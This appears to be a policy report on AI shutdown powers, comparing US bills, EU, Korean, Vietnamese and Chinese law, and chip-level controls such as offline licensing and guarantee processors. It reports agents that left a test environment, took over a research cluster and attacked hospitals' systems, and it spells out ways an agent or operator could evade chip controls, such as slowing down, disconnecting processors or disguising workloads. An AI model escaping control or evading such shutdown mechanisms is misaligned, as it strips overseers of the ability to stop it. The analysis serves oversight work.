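The two servers are far below the California threshold. Their sixteen chips would need about a century to do 10²⁶ calculations, even at their highest theoretical speed. Under the federal bill, the fine-tuned model probably counts as a covered system, since its development includes the original $400 million of training. But Homeland Security could not order the firm to stop it, because the firm is not a covered company.

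Small changes to the example would change the result. If the firm had fine-tuned and run the model through the original developer's online service, the weights would have been on servers the developer controlled, and the federal bill would require the developer to be able to suspend the firm's account. If the firm earned $500 million from the agent, the federal bill would apply to the firm directly. If the firm used the agent only inside its own business, the federal bill would not apply, however large the firm was. SB 1047 would have applied if the firm had used ten or twenty times as much computing power for fine-tuning.

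The cloud provider could still turn off the servers voluntarily, at the risk of a lawsuit if it was wrong. An official order would give the provider legal protection, but under H.R. 9917 the Secretary cannot issue it one. CISA could try to change the definition of a covered company to include such providers, though it would have to consider the burden on small businesses, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to include companies that only rent out servers.

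### Where the federal bills stand

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If Congress does not, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also favours requiring a kill switch, as MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports.

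The Senate has a rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Its sponsor, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried in September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name a week later.

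Kennedy wants the companies that own the models, and no government, to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, gives officials no access to a developer's servers, according to the news agency Anadolu Agency, so the company would operate the switch under that bill too. The disagreement is over whether an official should be able to order the company to use it.

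Two other federal bills, both bipartisan, address related issues. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from September, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write standards for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The FRONTIER Act deals with oversight of advanced models and, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own substantive rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to keep state laws that offer stronger protections. Lieu also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would leave room for another bill like SB 1047.

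No state has a general shutdown requirement for AI models. In September, Oregon's governor ordered officials to consider a kill switch for certain systems that the state buys. Such a condition would bind only the state's suppliers, but it would not need Congress to act. A California bill on companion chatbots, which also failed to become law, would have required a chatbot to stop talking to a user who showed signs of crisis twice within 72 hours until a human moderator reviewed the case.

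### Objections and replies

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, presents H.R. 9917 as an answer to the Fable 5 withdrawal and the Hugging Face attack. The bill's text does not fit either incident well. Fable 5 had not caused mass harm, hidden anything or escaped control. Lieu has said that a company must be able to turn off a model with unexpected capabilities, but those capabilities alone would not let the Secretary order a shutdown.

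Anadolu Agency concludes that the Hugging Face attack might not have triggered the Act because it began in a structured test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment before they attacked. Even if the Act applied, an order could not have reached OpenAI in time.

The sponsors' case is stronger for a slower emergency, in which officials know which model is responsible and its developer refuses to act. No such emergency has occurred, but the supporters are right that no federal law guarantees a developer could shut its model down. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability. The poll gives Congress a reason to take an interest, but it isn't evidence that the capability would work.

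Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that officials could use the bill in time, but he worries more about misuse. He told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to use the bill wrongly or create new problems than to stop an attack. He also thinks a government switch over an information technology raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. Lawmakers dropped a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010 partly because of similar concerns about speech.

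The bill's wording partly supports this concern. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the service's own terms. After an incident, the Secretary could order such a suspension. A Secretary could therefore use a minor incident to cut off a critic's account, and would have to defend the order as proportionate only if the company challenged it. The user has no stated right to appeal.

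The sponsors point to the graduated response and the reporting duty as limits on this power. It is more useful to compare the bill with the June export order to Anthropic, which gave neither reasons nor an end date. H.R. 9917 would at least require a finding and a report to Congress, and provide a route to court. But it would not repeal the export power, so an administration that disliked these limits could use export law again.

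Thierer also warns of a lowest common standard, in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. He offers no evidence that this would happen with AI, but it is a reasonable worry about this bill's minimum. OpenAI lacked adequate monitoring of its tests in July, and the bill does not require such monitoring. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, makes a similar point, calling a kill switch "not enough" and urging continuous automated monitoring. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches that humans control. The two ideas are compatible, because a monitor that finds a dangerous agent is of limited use unless someone can stop it.

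Thierer argues that the bill would burden American companies but not affect Chinese systems. He cites commercial drones, where American approval rules held companies back and China came to dominate the market. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, replies that developers with reliable controls will win customers and release products faster. Both predictions are speculative. Keeping an off-switch probably costs little for companies that already have one, though a long mistaken shutdown could cost far more. The cost of keeping the switch seems unlikely to decide a race with China.

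Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that businesses could lose essential workflows overnight if officials used a shutdown switch too readily or without clear standards. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, also interviewed by ITPro, doubts that anyone could find every copy of an AI system on phones, laptops and private networks. She is right, but the problem applies mostly to models outside a developer's control. H.R. 9917 targets services that a company runs for others, where one company can usually reach all the servers involved.

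The timing does not support Reason's further claim that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The version that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

### Perez's alternative

Perez would extend the duty to every company that controls one of his six halting points. Developers, deployers, cloud providers, chip makers and data centres would have to keep a means of stopping the part of an AI system that they control, and use it on an authority's order. The duty would extend to the chips and the power supply, which neither SB 1047 nor H.R. 9917 expressly covers.

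The other main part of the proposal is emergency authority over infrastructure. The agency responsible for the AI system could issue orders to cloud providers, services that host models, and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. It could use this power only where necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- name the activity to stop and give reasons
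- limit disruption to other users
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary
- set the conditions for restarting and say who decides whether the company has met them

Affected companies would have a right to prompt review.

In the example of the mid-sized firm, the agency could order the cloud provider to turn off the two servers without waiting for a death or $100 million in damage. It could order the gateway to block the agent's requests at the same time, in case the agent had restarted on other servers. Because orders would expire quickly, a politically motivated one would be harder to sustain than under H.R. 9917.

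Perez wants the companies involved to have a binding interruption plan before the agent goes into service, because no single company can stop all of it. He cites Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the worm, but their coalition was voluntary, and one participant recalled that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

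The plans could become a burden because Perez proposes no minimum size for a company or model, whereas H.R. 9917 exempts small companies through its revenue threshold. An ordinary office agent may depend on a developer, a cloud provider and a dozen online services, and few businesses could negotiate a separate plan with each. Standard terms in cloud contracts might cover most cases, so that only agents that can do serious damage would need detailed plans and drills. Congress would also have to choose an agency with enough technical skill to coordinate the companies.

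An agency that depends on the developer's account of a model may fail to act in time. Perez therefore wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and tests, challenge the developer's findings and get an answer from the authority. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but these promises are voluntary. Companies that use AI systems would also see how the developer had tested them. If those companies provided credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and reach a reasoned decision by a deadline. These rights would have helped with the Hugging Face attack only if the evaluators had seen the warnings in May and someone had acted on them.

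The rest of the proposal covers cases where a stop fails. Equipment that an agent controls would need a manual switch that anyone nearby could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, when an AI system was unavailable. They would also have to keep essential records where the agent could not reach them.

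Perez would also delay some of an agent's actions so that people had time to cancel them. A bank might hold a transfer before completing it, or a storage service might keep deleted files recoverable. If the mid-sized firm's agent had tried to empty a hospital's account, staff could have cancelled the payment even if nobody had yet found the agent's servers. But delaying an urgent order for medicine could hurt a patient, so Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies the wait and allow exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

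## Shutdown powers and security duties in the European Union, Korea, Vietnam and China

Perez's proposal builds on a survey of forty AI governance instruments. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, six of them from Europe and Asia. None of the seven covers a deployed system's servers, chips or power supply. The European Union also requires data centres to protect themselves against attacks and accidents under cybersecurity law, which the survey leaves out.

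### How Perez chose the forty instruments

Perez included instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, plus the technical standards and company policies that apply alongside them. The forty consist of 28 national or EU instruments, three international ones, four technical standards and five sets of company commitments.

The survey excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving and hiring. It therefore omits the Texas vehicle code, which lets the state suspend a company's permission to run unsafe driverless vehicles. It also excludes laws that ban an output, such as deepfakes, and measures that cut off one user but leave the system running for everyone else. By the same logic, it would exclude the export controls that stopped Fable 5 and the Texas law on disconnecting large electricity users.

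These are the seven binding instruments.

| Instrument | What triggers a stop | Who acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A risk or a breach of the Act | Deployer, provider, national authority or European Commission | A system, its use or its availability in the EU |
| Korea's informatization act | Imminent harm to life or body | Any central government agency, by request | The running system |
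| Korea's AI act | A breach of safety duties | Science minister | The company's provision of the system |
| Vietnam's AI law | A serious incident | Developer, provider or state agency | The system |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected violation | Provider or regulator | The content or the service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | A major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected violation | Provider or regulator | The service |
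| California's AI Transparency Act | A customer disables the labelling of AI-made content | Provider, within 96 hours | That customer's use |

Seven out of forty understates how common binding stops are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem, and another twelve are not national or EU instruments. If the chatbot laws count as one and the twelve are excluded, seven of sixteen instruments contain a binding stop. But Perez counts generously. The seven include Korea's AI act only because an order to end a violation might force a company to withdraw its system, and they include California's law even though it leaves the system running for every other customer.

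The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but none commits the company to being able to stop a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closer by requiring developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off its features, and how long each would take to reach every place the system runs.

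### The stop button in the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run electricity networks. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to include a stop button or something similar that lets the people overseeing the system bring it to "a halt in a safe state".

The Act does not define a safe state. A program that sorts job applications can probably stop at any moment without much harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving patient records between two databases may leave some of them in neither. Perez points out that whether stopping is safe also depends on where someone halts the agent and what they preserve at each step, and that no instrument in the survey deals with this.

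Only the deployer's own staff can use the button, and no public authority can order them to press it. Under Article 26, the deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think following the provider's instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national authority. The suspension covers only that deployer's use, so a faulty triage program suspended by one hospital can keep running in others.

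Perez's main criticism is that the deployer must judge the risk but depends on the provider for information about it. This is true of hidden defects, which a hospital cannot find because it cannot inspect the model. The criticism matters less for visible defects, since a hospital's doctors would probably notice bad triage decisions before the provider did.

National authorities can order a provider to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and the provider has at most 15 working days to comply. Recall includes disabling a system already in use, so an authority can indirectly stop a running system. If the provider does not act, the authority can itself restrict or withdraw the system. A three-week deadline is reasonable for a biased recruitment program but far too long for an agent that is breaking into other companies.

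The Act also requires a deployer to inform the provider and the authority, and the provider to inform its distributors and other deployers, but it does not set the order in which they should act. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes it, legally becomes the provider even if the original developer still runs the model, so the duty to act may fall on a firm that cannot carry it out. The original developer must then give the firm technical access and other help, but mainly so that the firm can show that the system complies with the Act.

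As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because the technical standards were late and some countries had not appointed enforcement authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change in the law to 27 July. A company that sells a recruitment system in Europe today therefore has no duty under Article 14 to give it a stop button.

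### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding provision in the survey that covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is formally a request, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

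A developer could probably comply by closing its service to customers in the EU, and the model would keep running elsewhere. That is much easier than sorting users by nationality, which the American order to Anthropic required in June. Article 93 concerns models on the market, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model in July.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models. Signatories must consider loss of control as a risk, and they promise to withhold, restrict or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable. But each signatory decides for itself whether they are.

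The Code's security commitments are more specific. Signatories must decide which attackers they intend to withstand, including at least insiders, criminals and other outsiders without state backing, and protect the weights of unreleased models against them. They keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them and have independent testers check the defences. The Code also treats a model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights to outside systems. This no longer looks far-fetched, because OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster inside the company in July.

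Under these commitments, a developer has to protect its weights wherever it stores them, including in rented buildings. Cloud providers and facility operators have no duties under the Code, so the developer would need to write the protections into its contracts with them. Developers can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must still meet the Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity.

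### Security duties on data centres under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers cloud providers and companies that offer data-centre services to others if they have at least 50 staff, or if their annual turnover and assets both exceed €10 million. The larger ones count as "essential" and face regular inspections. Authorities normally inspect the rest only after signs of a problem. EU countries had until October 2024 to turn the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

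Coverage depends on a site's electrical capacity under the British Bill and on the size of the company under NIS2. NIS2 also excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. A developer that trained models only in its own data centre could therefore avoid the NIS2 duties, but the British Bill would cover that site if its capacity were above 10 MW. The gap is small at present because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the largest sites, also sell cloud services.

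Companies must take measures in proportion to their risks, including backups, crisis plans, access controls, encryption and checks on their suppliers. They must also protect the physical surroundings of their computers against threats such as fire and burglary. Managers must approve the measures and can be personally liable for failures. An essential company can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the others, the limit is €7 million or 1.4 per cent.

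Under the detailed rules for data centres, a company must report a complete outage, more than an hour of reduced service, or an intruder gaining physical access. The deadlines are much shorter than those for AI developers.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Cloud provider or data-centre company | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report within a month after that |
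| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days after a death, 15 days for other serious incidents |
| Code of Practice | Developer of a very powerful model | The same, plus 5 days for a serious security breach such as stolen weights |

A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, required governments to identify critical companies in eleven sectors by July 2026. Most of those companies must assess their risks, prepare resilience plans and report serious disruptions within 24 hours. Data-centre companies can be on the list, but Article 8 exempts them from these duties because NIS2 already covers them. Any listed company is also classed as essential under NIS2, whatever its size. The directive's duties can still apply to the power company that supplies a data centre.

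Article 32 of NIS2 also gives authorities something close to a shutdown power. They can issue binding instructions to an essential company on how to prevent or remedy an incident, and these could include isolating one customer's servers. A large cloud or data-centre company is supervised mainly by the country where it has its main EU office. If a company based in Ireland owned a site in Finland, Finnish officials would need help from Irish officials during an emergency there.

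### Two rented servers in Europe

To see how these laws would work together, suppose the mid-sized firm from the discussion of American bills runs its cyber agent on two rented servers in a shared building in Frankfurt, and the agent starts breaking into hospitals.

The AI Act would help little, even after the postponed rules take effect. A tool for commercial cyber operations is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act would not require the firm to have a stop button or suspend its own use. The Commission could ask the original developer to recall the model, but the developer does not control the firm's copy.

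NIS2 is more promising because it covers both the cloud provider and the operator of the building. The hospitals would have to send their first warnings within 24 hours, which might alert the authorities before anyone knew the cause. Once investigators had traced the attack, the German authority could try to instruct the cloud provider to isolate the two servers. The provider might object that its own service was working normally and that NIS2 exists to protect that service. A court might well uphold the instruction if the agent had stolen the provider's credentials, but the authority's case would be weaker if the firm was an ordinary paying customer.

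European courts may also be able to suspend hosting by injunction. Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026) raises this risk for data-centre operators, mainly in connection with disputes over copyright and AI. A hospital under attack would have a stronger claim to urgent help than a publisher. Perez's finding that no AI instrument covers the servers is accurate, but European officials could still improvise with laws written for other purposes. Those laws would not have required anyone to install or test the equipment beforehand.

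### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU's newest proposal for data centres treats shutdown mainly as a danger. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Any country where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", where permits would take no more than 12 months. Governments would consider the power grid, network connections, waste heat and the environment when choosing a zone. The zone rules do not require shutdown equipment or any particular level of security.

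*Special Compute Zones*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had proposed stricter rules, with three levels of protection within such zones. Most commercial AI would need standard cybersecurity. Companies training large models would have to design their systems to trust no user or device automatically and hire experts to attack their defences. The most sensitive public uses would need special hardware and staff vetted by intelligence agencies. The Commission's proposal includes the zones but not these levels, which is a missed opportunity because separate power circuits and strong walls are cheaper to build in from the start than to add later.

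The Commission is more worried that foreigners could turn off European services. Three non-EU companies control more than 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. The proposal would therefore create four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. Providers could assess themselves for the lowest level but would need an independent audit for the others.

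Providers under foreign control could qualify for the third level only if the Commission had approved their home country. That country must have no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service or that would block the supply of its most advanced technology. The American order to Anthropic came nine days after the Commission published this text.

This condition could clash with American plans for emergency shutdowns. If Congress adopted the emergency orders to cloud providers that Perez proposes, the Commission might decide that American cloud companies no longer qualified for the third level, and those companies could lose some public contracts in Europe. H.R. 9917 is less of a problem because it leaves out companies that only rent out servers. The Commission could reduce the conflict by allowing narrow emergency orders that identify a dangerous system and leave other customers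 unaffected, but the European proposal has no clear exception for such orders.

The Act is still far from becoming law. The two members of the European Parliament leading work on it presented their draft report in November. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Parliament's committees were due to discuss the draft on 1 December. They expect to vote on it in mid-March 2027, and the full Parliament is expected to vote in April. Parliament must then agree on a text with the Council, which represents national governments.

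techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* reports that, under the draft, private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and health, would also have to assess whether their most important activities need one of the three higher assurance levels. If those activities share computers with less important work, a company could comply by separating the two through technology, organisation or contracts. Technical separation would make it easier to shut down a dangerous AI system without affecting hospital systems on the same site, but separation by contract alone would not help in an emergency.

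### Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has had an explicit emergency-shutdown power since 2020, six years before the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, user or service provider to shut down an intelligent system or service if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Those asked must comply unless they have "good cause" not to.

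The trigger lets officials act before anyone is hurt, whereas H.R. 9917 mostly applies only after an incident has occurred. Officials also don't have to prove that the company broke a rule or rely on the company's judgement of the risk. But the harm must be physical, so the power would cover an agent that interfered with hospital equipment but not one that emptied bank accounts.

Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because every central agency has it and no agency is in charge. The health ministry might ask a hospital to disconnect an agent while the police asked the developer to leave it running so they could trace it. Article 60 provides no way to settle the disagreement, check that the agent has stopped or decide when it may restart.

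The companies may also be unable to obey. The science minister can publish minimum safety measures, including emergency shutdown methods, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company that ignored the recommendation might argue that its inability to stop the system was good cause for refusing. It is also unclear whether the article covers a facility operator that only houses other companies' servers, since such an operator may not develop, use or provide the AI system.

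Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, does not fix these defects. It requires companies to monitor and respond to safety accidents and to provide human oversight of high-impact systems. The science minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to do it.

### The Daejeon fire

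South Korea also recently had a large data centre shut down without a plan. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in Daejeon at the National Information Resources Service, which runs computer systems for the central government. Workers were moving the site's backup batteries at the time, and firefighters needed about 22 hours to put out the fire.

The fire destroyed 96 government systems, and staff had to shut down another 551 when the cooling failed, about 85 per cent of the 647 that went offline. People could not use their mobile identity cards, post-office banking or the main government website. Two weeks later, fewer than a third of the systems were working again.

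Officials did not know at first what they had lost, and raised the count from 647 to 709 after recovering the management system that held their inventory. The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no backup outside the building.

A planned shutdown would do less damage than the Daejeon fire, because it would not burn the servers and staff could restart them much sooner. Daejeon was also a government data centre rather than an AI one, and fewer people would depend on a site that only trained models. But an agency that used Article 60 to stop an AI system in a similar building could cause many of the same interruptions if it could not isolate the system. The operator could then make a fairly convincing case that it had good cause to refuse. The confusion over the count is also a strong reason to keep a list of essential services outside the building where they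 run.

### Vietnam and China

Vietnam has the most complete division of duties of any country in Perez's survey. Under Article 12 of its AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall an AI system that causes a serious incident and tell the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can also order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act.

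Older systems have until March 2027 to comply with the law, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Until then, the authorities can suspend any older system they think could cause serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This temporary rule is therefore better suited to emergencies than the permanent one. Neither rule requires companies to test a shutdown or save evidence, or specifies which company should act first when several run parts of the same system.

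China's powers mainly serve to control information. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that finds illegal content must stop producing and spreading it, remove it and correct the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Several departments enforce the rules, each under its own laws. An AI agent that attacked a power company without producing any illegal content would not fit these provisions well.

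The 2026 rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July and are closer to an emergency power. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. No other binding instrument in the survey requires companies to keep evidence when they stop a service. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large technology company, so an order to stop the service is the greater threat.

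The 2023 rules let China's internet regulator ask other agencies to take technical measures against AI services from abroad, which in practice would mean blocking them. Blocking a service could protect users in China within hours, but the model would keep running on servers that Chinese officials cannot reach.

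## Controls built into AI chips

A company or its staff must carry out every shutdown order described so far. A control inside the AI chip could still work if the operator refused to cooperate or kept its servers abroad. Engineers have worked out three designs. Location verification shows roughly where a chip is. Offline licensing stops a chip when its digital licence runs out. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees put a second processor next to the chip to enforce rules that an authority can update.

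### Location verification

Satellite positioning works badly inside buildings and is easy to fake, so the main proposal is to time how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the answer arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
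4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be away.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature shows whose key produced the answer. The time limits the distance because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the message has to travel both ways:

*maximum distance = reply time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2*

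A reply after 6 ms means that the chip is at most 6 × 200 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, near a data centre that has bought American chips. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away, would take at least 20 ms, so a chip that replies in 6 ms cannot be in China.

Indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign its response add delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the response time. An honest owner with a slow connection may therefore be unable to prove where a chip is, but a smuggler cannot make a chip in Shenzhen seem close to Singapore by adding delay.

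The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Radio links and new hollow fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per ms, so a cautious authority would assume that a chip replying in 6 ms could be up to 900 km away. If the chip takes 20 ms to sign its reply, the possible distance grows by another 2,000 km. The landmark could subtract those 20 ms, but a smuggler who had copied the key to a faster device could then appear up to 2,000 km closer than they are.

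Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a version that narrows the area by using several landmarks around the world. They count it as an advantage that nobody needs to enter the building and that the owner may reveal only a general location. In an emergency, having only a general location is a drawback, because a circle with a radius of 600 km covers more than a million square kilometres and responders would still need company records to find the right building.

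### Offline licensing

Offline licensing makes a chip stop working when its licence expires, as software companies have long done with subscription programs. The chip needs no internet connection, because staff can load the licence from a memory stick.

1. The authority signs a licence that names one chip and gives it an allowance, such as 720 hours of operation.
2. The chip checks the signature and stores the allowance in memory that its owner cannot rewrite.
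3. The chip deducts the time it spends running.
4. Before the allowance runs out, the owner applies for a renewal. The authority may first check where the chip is or who uses it.
5. If the authority refuses, the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero.

Each licence needs its own serial number so that the owner cannot load it twice. A licence that expires on a certain date needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back. A licence for a certain number of calculations needs no clock, but an allowance that lasts 30 days at full speed would last 300 days at a tenth of the speed, so an agent could slow down to keep running for longer. A licence for a certain number of hours with the chip switched on avoids both problems.

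Refusing renewal stops everything on the chip. This is fairly precise if an AI company owns the chip and uses it for one model. But if a cloud provider uses the chip to run a suspect agent one day and a hospital's software the next, the hospital loses it too.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can check the work, encrypt the results or block the chip. It can also sign statements for outsiders, so that a company could, for example, prove that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing without revealing the model.

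The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware (its built-in software). The chip's owner, a government or a group of governments could have the right to change them. The guarantee processor would need a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and would block the AI chip if it missed one. Whoever controlled the rules could shorten the interval in a crisis.

If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the private key and other secrets. It could also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip and ruin it permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A shutdown order could therefore block a chip but not destroy it.

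Shutting down a data centre cannot stop someone from running a stolen copy of a model elsewhere. Under one of the proposed rules, the guarantee processor could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the chip, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. A thief who copied a trillion-weight model could then not simply run it on two rented servers. An authority might also be able to stop one model at many sites by withdrawing its approval, while other models kept running on the same chips. Encryption would not help with models whose developers have already published the weights.

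The design also has to protect users from the people who set the rules. Petrie and colleagues consider a list of workloads that no later update could forbid. Such a list might protect a hospital from a political shutdown, but an agent could try to disguise its work as something on the list.

Nobody sells a chip with this full system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Some of the parts exist, such as the confidential computing offered on Nvidia's chips, which encrypts data in use and lets a customer verify some facts about the hardware. As of April 2025, it did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, which include most large training runs.

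### How quickly a chip could stop

An authority could respond to a dangerous model by refusing to renew 30-day chip licences. If the expiry dates are spread evenly over the month, the average chip would run for another 15 days. A trillion-weight model on two eight-chip servers needs 13 of the 16 chips, so it would stop when the fourth licence expires, after about a week on average. The operator could delay this by moving the model to the chips with the most time left on their licences.

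Daily licences would cut the wait for a shutdown to a day at most. The authority would then have to issue 50,000 licences a day for a single 100-megawatt site, and if its computers failed for more than a day, every licensed chip would stop.

If the chips had guarantee processors that needed updates every three months, the same site would lose about 550 chips a day. An authority could send a new rule to a connected processor within minutes, but an operator that wanted to resist would disconnect the processor and keep using the chip until the next update was due.

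| | Location verification | Offline licensing | Flexible guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a chip? | No | Yes | Yes, if the rules allow it |
| Longest wait if the operator resists | Does not apply | Time left on the licence | Time left until the next required update |
| What else stops | Nothing | Everything on the chip | Depends on the rule |
| In products in December 2026 | Yes, as software for some customers | No known AI chip | No, though some parts exist |

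Staff can isolate a server in minutes, so a chip control is a poor first response to an agent that is already attacking hospitals. OpenAI took nine days to identify its agents in July. In that time, 30-day licences would have stopped less than a third of the chips, even if someone had known on the first day which renewals to refuse. Licences make more sense against an operator that defies an order for weeks, or against stolen and smuggled chips.

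### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which concerns smuggling and would not let anyone switch a chip off. Representative Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) and Senator Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) introduced the House and Senate versions in May 2025. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, lists Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, among the original co-sponsors.

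The first House version of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips, using "feasible and appropriate" techniques. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* reports that exporters would also have had to tell the department if someone diverted or tampered with a chip. Officials would have studied further security mechanisms every year for three years and could have made some of them compulsory.

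Later drafts gave companies more choice. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from July of that year, accepts any of these methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certificates from an American company, or its subsidiary, that keeps the chips under its continuous and secure control
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
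- other methods that the Commerce Department approves

The amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June allows a year instead of 180 days. It calls for a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it leaves out chips that stay in the United States, which has received most of the AI compute added since 2022.

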